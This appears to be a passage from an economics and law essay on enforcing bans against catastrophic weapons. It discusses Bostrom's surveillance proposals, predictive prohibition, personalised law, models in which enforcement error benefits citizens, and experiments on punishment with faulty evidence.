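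*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom estimates that halving their number would cut the risk from such technologies by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone. If one person could kill everyone, the world would hardly be safer with 4,000 such people than with 8,000. In the biologists' example, by contrast, the harm is fixed at 200 million per attacker, and whether to have a ban depends on the base rate. Neither Bostrom's figure nor the reply's doubt about motives is nearly enough to establish whether that rate is one in a million or one in a billion.

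Bostrom illustrates intensive policing with the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI software would send suspicious scenes to a human officer. The officer might first ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, then send an inspector or a drone. The police would arrest only the few people who ignored repeated warnings. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

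Bostrom also suggests that, without such a system, a frightened state might imprison anyone who seemed to have more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The predictor that misses 1% of dangerous biologists flags about a thousand harmless people for each dangerous one. Each person it flags therefore has only about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, so even the 1% rule would leave them all free. In his notes, Bostrom mentions milder measures for people under weak suspicion, such as denying them the necessary equipment or making only them wear the tags.

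Bostrom told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". Its argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and it leaves open whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. One danger he lists is that people who believe everything is on the record might become guarded and conventional, a danger that would remain even with a perfect predictor.

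### How long the enforcer can wait

If the enforcer could reliably stop an attack at the last moment, it could allow the early steps. Bostrom notes that interception depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether anyone can distinguish them from conduct that should stay legal. These may all differ between a project's early and late stages. For every team that wants a weapon, thousands of harmless teams might study how a virus spreads, but few of the harmless teams would have a reason to grow large amounts of a deadly strain.

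In a simple model, an enforcer finds a suspicious project that has probability p of being a weapon, which would do harm H if not stopped. The enforcer can stop the project now, which always works but does harm c to the team if the project is harmless. Or it can wait until the project's purpose is clear, which does no harm to a harmless team, but a last-minute attempt to stop a weapon fails with probability f. The enforcer should stop the project early if p × f × H is greater than (1 − p) × c.

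| Situation | Harm from a weapon | Chance that a late stop fails | Cost of an early stop to a harmless team | Suspicion needed to act early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow response | 1,000 | 10% | 1 | 1% |
| Fast response | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 50% |
| Slow response, damage mostly repairable | 10 | 10% | 1 | 50% |
| Slow response, brief pause instead of closure | 1,000 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| Fast response, catastrophic harm | 200 million | 0.1% | 1 | 0.0005% |

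A fast enforcer can usually wait unless the harm is catastrophic. It can also wait when the damage is slow or reversible. In Bostrom's example, dangerous greenhouse emissions take time to build up, so the state can hold polluters to account afterwards and tolerate a few who escape.

Because a brief pause does little harm to any one team, the enforcer should impose it on far more teams than it would a harsher measure. If one project in a thousand were a weapon, every project would exceed the 0.01% threshold and every team would face a pause. Each pause would be trivial, but researchers might still mind working under an authority that could interrupt them at any time.

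Better prediction can lead the enforcer to act later or earlier. It can wait longer if it can reliably recognise weapons near the end. But suppose its response is slow, as in the table's top row, and one project in a thousand is a weapon. Without a predictor, no project reaches the 1% level, so the enforcer leaves them all alone until the end. With a predictor that catches 90% of weapons projects and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, a flagged project has about an 8% chance of being a weapon, and the enforcer should close it early. Among a million projects, it would close about 10,000 harmless ones that it would previously have left alone until their purpose was clear.

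The effect of prediction on innocent people depends partly on what the enforcer would do without it. A good predictor frees most people if the enforcer would otherwise ban everything, but it gives the enforcer a reason to interfere with some of them if it would otherwise wait. The US Border Patrol's tips to local police work in the second way, because they lead officers to stop drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime. Some critics object on moral grounds to any action against people who haven't yet committed an offence, and their objection applies more strongly to this second use of prediction.

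Technology can also delay the last safe moment. Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, contrasts a speed bump, which a driver can still take too fast, with a car that cannot exceed the speed limit. The equivalent in biology would be a DNA synthesis machine that could not make the weapon's genes. Bostrom similarly proposes that a few closely monitored companies sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that laboratories don't need their own machines. Most biologists could then keep doing their experiments, but they would lose some privacy and control.

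The enforcer may still have to build its monitoring system long before it needs it. Bostrom warns that a scientific paper could turn into a recipe for mass destruction within hours or days, while building a reliable surveillance system would take years. A state could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, but he acknowledges that a later government could switch it on for worse purposes. An enforcer that waits to intervene in a particular project could therefore still watch everybody from the start.

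### People who adapt to the predictor

These calculations assume that people behave the same way whatever the predictor looks for, but harmful applicants have a strong incentive to adapt. In the example with 10,000 applicants, if the harmful ones learned enough to reduce the catch rate from 99% to 90%, ten of them would get through and do 10,000 of harm. The harmless applicants cleared with them would produce only 9,801 of benefit, so the authority should return to a total ban.

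Harmless people also adapt. If the predictor treats certain purchases or foreign collaborators as suspicious, they may give these up even though nobody has forbidden them. Dangerous people can do the same, and the indicator may then stop being useful after everyone has made sacrifices to avoid it. Some people will also decide not to apply, and a count of 99 wrongful refusals would not include the projects they never proposed. Kaplow's basic analysis takes the flow of applicants as given, but he notes that drug approval decisions also affect companies' incentives to do research.

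Casey and Niblett, in *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law* (2019), suggest a partial remedy for evasion, with tax law as their main example. The government would commit itself to a rule in advance but reveal its content only after people had acted. Taxpayers couldn't search the rule for loopholes, and the government couldn't change it to punish people it disliked. But taxpayers would still have to guess the rule's content, so Casey and Niblett recommend the method only where evasion is a bigger problem than uncertainty.

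That is a problem for an enforcer that wants to shrink its shadow. When it punishes past acts, it can publish what it forbids and keep its detection methods secret. But when it grants or refuses permission based on a prediction, the indicators the predictor uses become, in effect, part of the rule. Publishing them lets dangerous people avoid them, while hiding them leads harmless people to leave a wider margin of caution. Indicators that are hard to fake would ease this problem more than secrecy would, and physical evidence of what a laboratory is making is probably harder to fake than a pattern of purchases.

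### Replacing crude rules with individual directives

Precursor bans are one of many kinds of crude rules that authorities use when they can't measure what matters directly. The state can't easily measure maturity, so it sets a minimum age for driving, which excludes careful teenagers along with reckless ones. The University of Chicago Law School's *What If We Each Had Our Own Laws?* (2022) gives another example, speed limits that are the same for all drivers regardless of skill and experience.

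Casey and Niblett, in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), predict that machines will replace many such rules with "micro-directives". Lawmakers would set a goal, and software would translate it into a vast catalogue of commands and send each person the one for their situation. Günther quotes their example of a 51.2 mph speed limit for a driver with twelve years of experience on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m.

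Because the command would arrive before the act, people wouldn't need to predict how a court would judge them or understand the reasoning behind the command. Casey and Niblett point out that a smart traffic light may process a great deal of information, but the driver sees only red or green. A virologist who received a reliable green light before each experiment could work up to the limit of what was safe, even if she couldn't follow the analysis.

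Ben-Shahar (2022), in *What Is Personalized Law?*, makes a similar proposal, based on a book he wrote with Ariel Porat. The age at which someone may drive, buy alcohol or fly a plane could depend on an individual safety score. People who posed more risk would face stricter rules, and the state could relax the rules for others. Ben-Shahar accepts that the approach is poorly suited to constitutional rights, and that it must not label people dangerous because of past discrimination against them.

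Personal scores would also give people reasons to change themselves. Ben-Shahar and Porat (2016), in *Personalizing Negligence Law*, analyse how personalised standards of care affect people's investment in their skills and other characteristics. A driver might take lessons to earn a higher speed limit, which would be good. But if the law required more care from skilled people because they could provide it more easily, it would discourage people from becoming skilled.

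Some evidence suggests that individual predictions can do better than officials' discretion. Casey and Niblett cite a study of bail decisions, mainly in New York, in which machine learning assessed defendants' risk more accurately than judges did. With its predictions, courts could have detained fewer people while also reducing crime by those they released. This is the kind of improvement one would expect from Kaplow's rule, although, as the researchers recognise, some judges may have been pursuing other aims. *Micro-Directives and Computational Merger Review* argues that prediction could similarly reduce both kinds of mismatch in merger control, where the current rules cover some harmless mergers and miss some harmful ones.

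But the software needs a precise objective. Casey and Niblett note that a program designed only to minimise car accidents would set the speed limit at zero. An enforcer designed only to prevent plagues could likewise forbid all biological research, even if its predictions were perfect. Its drafters would have to specify how to measure the value of harmless research and how much risk to accept in exchange for it. Lawmakers can set the 55 mph limit without stating such a trade-off.

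Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The Death of Law?*, agree that general rules always cover some cases they shouldn't. But they argue that replacing these rules with individual directives would replace law itself with "technological management". The state would treat people as objects to assess rather than as agents who can take responsibility for their own lives. Officials would also be less answerable for the content of the directives, because nobody could explain the directives as the community's reasoned decisions. Endicott and Yeung would still allow personalised directives in some areas, within a framework of general rules.

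Their position also makes long-term planning easier. A virologist choosing a field needs to know what she will be free to do in ten years, but a micro-directive can change as quickly as conditions do. An enforcer could publish stable general rules and use individual directives only to permit things those rules forbid. Biologists could then plan around the published rules, and better prediction would only give them more freedom than they had planned for.

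## Models in which error protects the people being policed

An enforcer that used individual directives only to relax its general rules would have to know a great deal about people and use that knowledge in their favour. Other models drop one of these assumptions. In some, the enforcer means well, but its rule is crude and it can't see why anyone would want to break it. In others, it knows a great deal about people but has aims of its own. In both cases, an enforcer that makes mistakes or misses things may be better than one that doesn't.

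### How noise can improve a crude rule

A rule with a sharp threshold takes no account of how much each firm would gain by crossing it. *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen* (Lang 2016) studies an authority that sets such a threshold without knowing those gains. One example is a European competition rule that exempts certain restrictive contracts if the firms' market shares are below 30%. If the authority measures market shares perfectly, a firm with 25% can use such a contract even if it gains almost nothing, while a firm with 35% can't, even if it would gain a great deal. If the measurements are unreliable, the smaller firm risks a penalty, so it won't use a contract of little value. The larger firm might escape a penalty, so it will use the contract if it gains enough.

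Suppose biologists propose experiments whose expected harm to other people and value to the biologist each range from 0 to 100, with every combination equally likely. The enforcer wants people to run only the experiments whose value exceeds their expected harm, but it can measure only the harm. The best limit it can set on expected harm is 50. The penalty for exceeding the limit is 100, which will deter anyone who is sure of being penalized.

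| Enforcer's error in measuring harm | Average net benefit per proposed experiment |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5 |
| Up to 25 either way | 15.6 |
| Up to 50 either way | 16.7 |
| Up to 100 either way | 15.6 |
| Verdict by coin toss | 12.5 |

In this example, a perfectly accurate enforcer does no better than one that tosses a coin. The accurate enforcer sorts experiments by harm alone. The coin sorts them by value alone, since everyone faces an expected penalty of 50 and only people with more than that to gain go ahead. When errors run up to 50 either way, the chance of a penalty rises steadily with the harm, and the expected penalty equals the harm. Biologists then go ahead exactly when their experiment is worth it. (This perfect fit depends on the even spread of values and errors, and Lang notes that it does not hold in general.)

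At the best level of error, biologists give up a quarter of the permitted experiments and carry out a quarter of the forbidden ones. Both the shadow and the slack are useful here, because the permitted experiments they give up would do more harm than they are worth, and the forbidden ones they carry out are worth more than the harm they do. But compared with the accurate enforcer, half of the biologists are worse off and only an eighth are better off, and the average gain after penalties across all biologists falls from 25 to 16.7. The biologists with very valuable forbidden experiments benefit, as does the public, which collects enough in penalties to cover the harm.

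Lang proves more generally that a small amount of noise increases welfare. He assumes that the authority has drawn its line in the best place, that the penalty doesn't vary with the harm, and that harm rises faster than private gain along whatever scale the authority measures. He also assumes that firms care only about their average gains and losses, and that they know their own position but not how the authority will measure it. In Lang's numerical examples, the best amount of noise raises welfare by 30% to 305%, but too much noise reduces it. Lang does not recommend writing vague laws on purpose.

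Error helps in the model because some of the people whose acts would cross the line ought to go ahead. That is no reason to allow error in enforcing the ban on the weapon itself, because no private gain could justify an engineered plague, and the enforcer shouldn't make an exception for the people who want one most.

### Uncertainty in place of individual standards

In *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024) find a similar benefit in rules about how careful people must be. The courts in their model can't tell what care costs each person, so they require the level that is best for someone with average costs. Suppose a laboratory's expected damage is 1 divided by its units of care, and a unit of care costs 1 on average. The courts then require 1 unit. A laboratory that pays 0.25 per unit ought to take 2 units, but it stops at 1 because the law requires no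 more. A laboratory that pays 2.25 per unit ought to take two-thirds of a unit, but it takes 1 to avoid liability. The common standard wastes 0.25 in each case.

If the laboratories aren't sure what the courts will require, each extra bit of care slightly reduces their risk of liability, so those with lower costs of care take more of it. But a very small amount of uncertainty can make matters worse, because it mainly leads laboratories to add a margin of caution. In the paper's main numerical example, total costs rise at first as uncertainty increases, then fall almost to the ideal level, then rise again as people come to expect that care will make little difference.

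Uncertainty also helps when people don't know what is normal and judge by their own case. A laboratory that finds it easy to take care will tend to assume that others do too and expect the courts to demand a lot, while one that finds it hard will expect them to demand less. They may each then choose a level of care closer to their own ideal than they would if they knew the rule. But the same habit can do harm under a ban on "abnormally dangerous" activities because, as Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci point out, people who do dangerous things may think them normal.

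An enforcer that told every biologist exactly what was permitted would remove this useful ignorance, so it would need another way to allow for differences between people.

### Seeing people's reasons, or charging for harm

Lang's argument for noise no longer holds if the authority can observe both what people stand to gain and how much harm they risk, because it can then permit exactly the right acts. A superintelligent enforcer might be able to observe both. But biologists would have an incentive to exaggerate the value of their work, and the enforcer might have to investigate their plans, their finances and perhaps their private lives to learn its real value.

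The enforcer could avoid these inquiries by charging for harm. Lang shows that an authority that measures harm accurately and sets the penalty equal to it gets the same result without knowing anyone's reasons. In the example of the proposed experiments, such a charge would produce the full 16.7 with no error. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci likewise note that people choose the right level of care on their own if they have to pay for all the damage they cause, careless or not.

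Noise is therefore a rough substitute for a penalty that varies with the harm. It would still have some use if penalties were costly to impose. Lang finds that the authority should then ignore harms below some threshold and charge in full for those above it. This brings back a jump in the penalty, which a little noise can smooth out. Noise is less useful for this purpose if the enforcer can impose penalties cheaply.

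### Research with unknown results

Immordino and Polo (2008), in *Judicial Errors and Innovative Activity*, model a firm that has to invest in research before it learns whether the resulting product, such as a genetically modified seed, will be beneficial and legal or harmful and illegal. In the standard model of fines, mistaken convictions and mistaken acquittals both weaken deterrence, but in this model they have opposite effects on research. Mistaken convictions discourage research by taking away some of the profit from beneficial products, while mistaken acquittals encourage it by letting the firm keep the profit from harmful ones.

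If research does enough good on average, the best policy in the model is not to enforce the rule at all. If the law required fines anyway, missed violations would have some value in encouraging worthwhile research.

If research does more harm than good on average, the enforcer wants less of it and may therefore prefer to stay inaccurate. Suppose that a fifth of successful projects lead to a product that does 1,000 of harm, and the rest to products that do 100 of good. The average result is a loss of 120. The firm earns 60 from any new product, and the largest possible fine is 50. If the enforcer examines every new product and makes no mistakes, the firm pays the fine a fifth of the time and earns 50 on average from each success. If the enforcer judges no better than a coin toss, the firm pays half the time and earns only 35 on average, so it does less research.

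Immordino and Polo consider a case where research is harmful on balance but most results are beneficial. They find that if the enforcer can reduce missed violations and wrongful findings only together, it should spend nothing on accuracy. If it can reduce them separately, it should reduce only missed violations and leave wrongful findings as common as they would be if it decided by coin toss. The enforcer uses these errors to drive people out of research, so they don't protect researchers.

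The result holds only if fines are smaller than the profit from a new product, so that a firm always uses what it discovers. If the enforcer could instead block harmful products, accuracy would be very valuable, because the enforcer would stop the harmful fifth and let the rest through. The average success would then bring a net gain of 80 instead of a net loss of 120, and the enforcer would have reason to want more research. But it can't block a discovery that does harm as soon as others learn of it, such as a published method for making a plague at home. In that case it may want to discourage the whole line of research, though a ban would do this more openly than a reputation for false accusations.

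### What people keep when an authority can't tell them apart

An enforcer with aims of its own might use what it knows to take things from people. Suppose an authority controls permission for an activity that is worth 60 to one person and 100 to another. If it can't tell them apart, it does best to charge 60, because both will pay and it collects 120, whereas only one would pay 100. The person who values the activity at 100 keeps a gain of 40. Economists call this an information rent, a gain that a person keeps because the authority can't observe something about her. An authority that knew both values would charge each person her full value, collect 160, and leave neither with any gain.

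The authority could demand work, political loyalty or silence instead of money, up to the point where the person would rather give up the activity.

An authority's ignorance doesn't protect everyone. If three people valued the activity at 100 and one at 60, an authority that couldn't tell them apart would charge 100, and the fourth person would not take part. A better-informed authority would let her take part but charge her 60, leaving her no better off. Better information can therefore shrink the shadow by leading more people to do what the rules allow, while also taking away everything they gain from it.

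An authority could extract these information rents without accusing an innocent person, because it needs to know what people want, not whether they broke a rule. The same knowledge would let a well-meaning enforcer make exceptions for people with good reasons. Charging for harm is safer because the enforcer needs to know only what an experiment might do to others. A monitor that reveals little beyond whether someone broke a rule would also leave these rents largely intact.

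### Accurate scores and political obedience

*Digital Dystopia* (Tirole 2021) examines how a government could use accurate information to win obedience without fines or prison. In the model, people want others to think they are reliable. The government observes how they treat one another and whether they comply with its political wishes. It then publishes a single score, which is good only for people who treat others honestly and comply. Others can't tell whether a bad score belongs to a cheat or a dissenter, so an honest dissenter loses her reputation for honesty.

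For example, suppose a good name raises her payoff by 30 and political obedience lowers it by 20. If the government published two separate scores, she would dissent, because the people she deals with don't care about her politics. With a single score, she would obey.

The scores in Tirole's model contain no errors. He finds that combining people's scores for obedience with their scores for how they treat others can increase obedience while making people treat one another worse, because those who refuse to obey get no credit for behaving well and have an excuse for their bad scores. Only a sufficiently autocratic government would accept this trade-off. The method works best where people mostly deal with strangers. In the basic model it fails among family and close neighbours, who already know whom they can trust. The government can also give bad scores to people who associate with dissenters,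 which leads people to drop their friends, as they did in East Germany under much cruder surveillance.

Tirole calls the paper an exercise in social science fiction and does not argue that such scores have yet produced a dystopia. In a much milder existing example, Booking.com ranks hotels for travellers partly by whether they pay its commission on time, although this matters far more to Booking.com than to its customers.

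An enforcer with a one-line mandate could treat biologists in a similar way. Suppose it issued certificates of trustworthiness that universities and suppliers came to rely on, and withheld them from its critics as well as suspected weapon-makers. A university couldn't tell the two groups apart and might refuse to hire either. Biologists would learn to keep quiet, even though the enforcer had not punished anyone for criticism.

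### When repression becomes cheaper

A government that wants only to stay in power may use better technology to stop opposition before it forms. Dragu and Lupu (2021), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, model a contest between such a government and an opposition group. The government decides how much effort to put into preventing the group from organising, and the group decides how much effort to put into bringing the government down. Technology makes both kinds of effort cheaper. The formulas in their worked example give these results:

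| Level of technology | Chance that the government stops the group from organising | Group's effort | Chance that the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.4 | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 8% |
| 3 | 90% | 0.3 | 3% |

Better technology makes the government more likely to fall when the technology is at a very low level, and safer above a level of about 0.58. Preventive repression rises with the technology at every level. Dragu and Lupu show that it would rise even if the technology helped only the opposition, because the government would expect more trouble and act earlier. They also point out that a fall in state violence can be a bad sign, since a government that prevents groups from forming has no protests to put down.

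The model is about the cost of repression and doesn't include mistaken accusations, so it doesn't directly show how accuracy would matter. But it shows that fear of a capable government can make people give up political activity even when the government has made no mistake about them. The government in the model represses people because they threaten its power, so it would have no reason to stop if it could identify its opponents perfectly.

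### Promises to ignore information

An enforcer could start with a narrow mandate and promise to ignore everything else it saw. Economists have studied why such promises are hard to keep. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) shows that easier access to information about someone's performance can make it harder to commit to threats, which weakens that person's incentives. For example, an employer who sees only that a project failed may find it easy to dismiss whoever was in charge. An employer who can find out that a good manager was unlucky will want to make an exception, and managers who expect exceptions may not try as hard.

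That result is about threats, and an enforcer that struggled to carry out its threats would be less frightening. But a promise not to use information against people can be just as hard to keep. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) models a central planner who learns from a firm's output how much the firm can produce, then revises its incentives. Firms expect this and produce less, to avoid more demanding terms later.

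The same thing could happen to the person who values an activity at 100. Suppose the authority charges everyone 60 for a basic licence and another 20 for an extra that only someone who values the activity highly would want. If she buys the extra, the authority learns that she values the activity highly and charges her 100 for next year's basic licence. The extra therefore costs her 60 in all, 20 now and 40 next year, and she will go without it unless it is worth more than that to her. She then gives up something permitted because of how the authority would use the information, even though it has made no error.

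If the authority can't promise to ignore information, it may do better not to receive it. *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (Crémer, 2009) shows that cutting the flow of information between the two sides can strengthen people's incentives to reveal what they know. An authority that deals with many people also has some reason to keep its word, because those who see it betray one person may stop cooperating. But this protection depends on the authority needing their cooperation, so an enforcer that could already see everything would lose little by breaking its promises.

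A superintelligent enforcer built to watch for weapons might go beyond that task for good reasons. If it saw a man preparing to murder his wife, almost everyone would want it to intervene. After that, people might ask it to stop child abuse, then fraud, then tax evasion. Each addition would be less serious than the one before but just as easy to enforce, because the enforcer would already have the information. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, detection that covers many offences at once allows lower penalties for petty ones. Such detection also removes one of the main reasons for leaving petty offences alone, the expense of looking for them. A biologist planning her career would have to guess where the additions would stop.

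### What a binding mandate would have to bind

Defenders of accuracy can reply that the danger in these models comes from the enforcer's power to use information for its own ends. If the authority knew that an activity was worth 60 to one person and 100 to another but could not charge them, both people would keep the full value and be better off than under an ignorant authority that charged 60. Similarly, a mandate that really confined the enforcer to stopping weapons would restore the favourable results of the earlier models, in which a more accurate enforcer has less reason to burden innocent people.

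To achieve this, the prohibitions must be tightly defined as well as few. Tirole mentions offences such as "spreading fake news" and "damaging the dignity or interests of the state", which a government can stretch to cover whatever it dislikes. A ban on "contributing to biological weapons" could be stretched just as far. The mandate would also have to fix the penalties and the evidence threshold, since an enforcer with a better test could otherwise use that test to accuse more people.

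An enforcer that decides which laboratories to inspect first, or how quickly to clear them, can charge for favours or punish its critics without convicting anybody. Its mandate would have to tie these decisions to the risk of weapons, and stop the enforcer from passing what it learns to the police or employers, or combining it into a general score.

The enforcer could keep such promises more easily if it never had the information. A monitor inside a DNA synthesis machine could report only whether an order matched the weapon's genes, and the enforcer would then have no tax records or private conversations to ignore. But such a narrow monitor could miss a weapon made in an unexpected way.

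Someone also has to enforce the legal limits on repression. Dragu and Lupu suggest that their model can be read in reverse, with legal limits making preventive repression harder. In the version of their example where technology helps only the government, when the technology level drops from 3 to 1, the government's chance of keeping the group from organising falls from 75% to 50%, and the group's effort doubles. But the government in that version is always better off when repression is easier, so it would remove the limits if it could. Courts, rival parties or foreign powers might stop an ordinary government from doing so. A singleton would face no outside power, so the limits would have to come from how people built it, or from their keeping control of something it needed. None of these models shows how to do either.

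A mandate can also be too hard to change. A permanent one would preserve its drafters' mistakes, such as a definition of the weapon that also covers a live vaccine. One solution would be to let people narrow or remove a prohibition fairly easily, but require much wider agreement to add one. However, if someone invented a different but equally deadly weapon, the enforcer would have to leave it alone until enough people agreed to extend the mandate.

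## Laboratory and field studies of error and certainty of punishment

The models assume certain things about how ordinary people respond to errors and penalties, and researchers have tested some of these assumptions directly. In these studies, paid students chose whether to steal under courts with known error rates, groups fined their members on faulty evidence, and researchers followed offenders after police added them to a DNA database. Most of the studies count violations and few count the permitted things people gave up, so they provide more evidence about slack than about the shadow.

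### A theft game with a faulty court

In the standard model of fines, mistaken convictions weaken deterrence exactly as much as mistaken acquittals. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested this with 192 students in Milan. Each student started with some money, usually 10 euros, and decided whether to take 10 euros from an anonymous partner. A convicted thief kept the stolen money but paid a fine of 10 euros.

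In the first experiment, with 48 students, 29% stole when the court made no errors. The share rose to 81% when the court acquitted half of the thieves, 87% when it convicted half of the honest students, and 77% when it acquitted a quarter of the thieves and convicted a quarter of the honest students. Under the model's formula, stealing adds 5 euros of expected punishment in each of these three cases, compared with 10 when the court made no errors. The formula therefore predicts about the same amount of theft in all three, and the results are close to that.

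The second experiment, in which 144 other students each made a single choice, showed a larger gap: 75% stole under wrongful acquittals and 92% under wrongful convictions. Rizzolli and Stanca found that the gap came from the money at stake and not, as they had suspected it might, from particular resentment of a court that punishes people for obeying. Under wrongful convictions, an honest student had an even chance of leaving with nothing, while a thief was sure to leave with 10 euros. When students started with 20 euros, so that a wrongful fine still left them with 10, theft under the same rate of wrongful convictions fell to 78%.

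These jumps probably exaggerate how much a more accurate court would reduce theft elsewhere. Because the fine equalled the gain, stealing and honesty paid the same under the perfect court, and any error made stealing more profitable. With a fine of 30, theft would have lost money on average even at the highest error rates in the experiment.

The students also could not opt out of the game. They could only steal or stay honest, so the experiment could not measure how many would have stayed away for fear of a wrongful fine, a response that Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts.

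### Groups that punish on bad evidence

In other experiments, people are also the enforcers. In a public-goods game, each member of a group receives some money and can keep it or contribute it to a common fund. Contributing raises the group's total earnings but lowers the contributor's own. Members can then pay to fine one another. When they have accurate information, they usually fine people who contribute little, which keeps contributions high.

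In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni gave some groups unreliable information about what their members contributed. The 192 participants in Bonn played ten rounds in groups of four, each with 20 units of money to keep or contribute per round. In some groups, everyone saw what the others had actually contributed. In others, each report was false 10% or 50% of the time and showed a random number instead.

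People punished more when they knew less, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They fined another member on 13% of possible occasions when reports were accurate and on 25% when reports were wrong half of the time, although they made each fine slightly smaller. Average contributions fell from 16.8 units to 11.3. After paying for the fines, groups with the inaccurate reports earned 31.2 units per person per round, while groups with equally bad information and no power to punish earned 35.3.

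At the 10% error rate, contributions were 16.4, almost as high as with accurate reports. But the extra fines used up the gains, so the groups did only about as well as groups that couldn't punish.

The game also provides rare evidence that punishment can reduce cooperation. For each penalty point they received, people who had given less than average raised their next contribution by about 0.7 units, while people who had given the average or more cut theirs by about 0.5. These responses were much the same whether or not reports were accurate, so errors did harm by shifting more of the fines onto people who had cooperated.

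In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner (2011) also varied the severity of punishment. Their 339 participants in Sydney played 50 rounds in groups of three and could contribute either all of their 20 units or none. In half of the treatments, the public record showed contributors as non-contributors 10% of the time but never the reverse, so every error was a false positive. Each unit spent on punishment took 3 units from the target in the regular version and 6 in the strong one.

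| Punishment available | Contribution, accurate records | Contribution, 10% error | Net profit, accurate records | Net profit, 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.59 | 4.04 | 22.80 | 22.02 |
| Regular | 12.40 | 9.60 | 23.66 | 19.10 |
| Strong | 17.61 | 16.04 | 25.45 | 23.48 |

Errors reduced earnings by less than 1 unit a round when nobody could punish, but by 4.6 units when regular punishment was available. With faulty records, groups with regular punishment earned less on average than groups with none, although the difference in group averages could be due to chance. Groups did better with strong punishment than with regular punishment, which is evidence against the idea that milder penalties always limit the harm from mistakes. Strong punishment led more people to contribute, so there were fewer occasions to punish. Multiplying the punishment points by their effect suggests that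 the average person lost about 3.9 units a round to other people's punishment when it was strong and about 4.3 when it was regular.

But accusations become less reliable as more people are deterred. Under regular punishment with faulty records, 48% of decisions were to contribute, and about 8% of the people recorded as non-contributors were innocent. Under strong punishment, 80% of decisions were to contribute, and the innocent share was about 29%. If 99% had contributed, the innocent share would have been 91%. An enforcer that deterred almost every weapons project would face the same problem, and would have to keep reducing its false positives to stop the innocent share of the accused from rising.

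A competent enforcer could avoid some of these groups' mistakes by keeping a record of each person's behaviour. The groups couldn't do this because both experiments hid members' identities from round to round. If errors are independent and occur 10% of the time, a steady contributor has a one in a thousand chance of three bad records in a row. An enforcer that waited for three would rarely punish such a person, but it couldn't wait that long for an offence as harmful as releasing a plague.

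People also seem to handle doubt better when they judge strangers' disputes than when they punish members of their own group. In Baumann and Friehe's *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, outside punishers responded to the quality of the evidence, but neither the harm nor the size of the sanction changed how often they punished. In Ottone's (2025) *Miscarriages of Justice in Judges’ Mind*, participants acting as judges were sensitive to both kinds of error and showed "compensatory leniency", adjusting verdicts and sentences together to balance the risks. Voting may also help, since groups in Ambrus and Greiner's (2019) *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* cooperated more and earned more when a majority had to approve each punishment, even with faulty records.

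The Bonn groups behaved very differently from an enforcer that sets its evidence threshold as Kaplow recommends, and they harmed themselves as a result. Their behaviour shows that the power to punish can do more harm than good when the evidence is poor, but it reveals little about an enforcer that follows a fixed rule. Some of the appeal of a central enforcer may depend on that difference. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016) let players move between institutions. The popularity of centralised punishment depended on how well players could observe one another and on whether cooperative players escaped punishment.

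### Effort withdrawn under control

People may also resent control that is completely accurate. In the experiment in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006), one participant decided how much to give to another, the principal, who played the part of an employer. Each unit given cost the giver one and was worth two to the principal. Before the giver chose, the principal could impose a minimum. Nobody could evade the minimum or be falsely accused of violating it. A purely selfish giver would therefore give exactly the minimum if the principal imposed one and nothing otherwise.

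Most people gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. In the version where the principal could require at least 10 units, participants gave 23 on average without the requirement and 17.5 with it. Most of those who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their choice. The economic models of fines cannot account for this reaction, because in them a requirement that people already exceed changes nothing.

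The effect has replicated, but in a weaker form. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the experiment four times with 476 people. They largely confirmed that control made some people give less, but the loss was usually too small to outweigh the benefit of forcing the least generous to give something. They then ran a version in which 228 people received a flat fee whatever they chose, and the loss clearly outweighed the benefit. Surveys about the shadow also ask people to imagine how they would respond to an authority, so the answers may overstate what they would do with something at stake.

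Results from real work and markets are mixed. Herz and Zihlmann (2024), in *Adverse effects of control*, introduced a control mechanism partway through a job for online workers and found that performance fell, mainly on difficult tasks and among workers who cared about more than the pay. Performance on simple tasks was unaffected. But Landry, Lange and colleagues, in *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*, found little sign of such effects in data from nearly 3,000 households. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) note that the share of control-averse people differs between studies in different countries, and suggest that the institutions people live under may affect how they react to control.

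For the biologists, the most likely loss of this kind is voluntary effort. A laboratory that had always taken more care than necessary might start doing only what the enforcer required. It might also lose researchers who work on hard problems out of interest, if they respond as the online workers did. More accurate enforcement would not help, because people in these experiments objected to the control itself.

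How the enforcer imposes control may matter more. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* reports an experiment in which control had smaller costs when a restriction applied in advance to everyone than when a principal aimed it at one person. A general ban on a weapon would presumably cause less offence than the same ban aimed at one party.

### DNA databases and the chance of being caught

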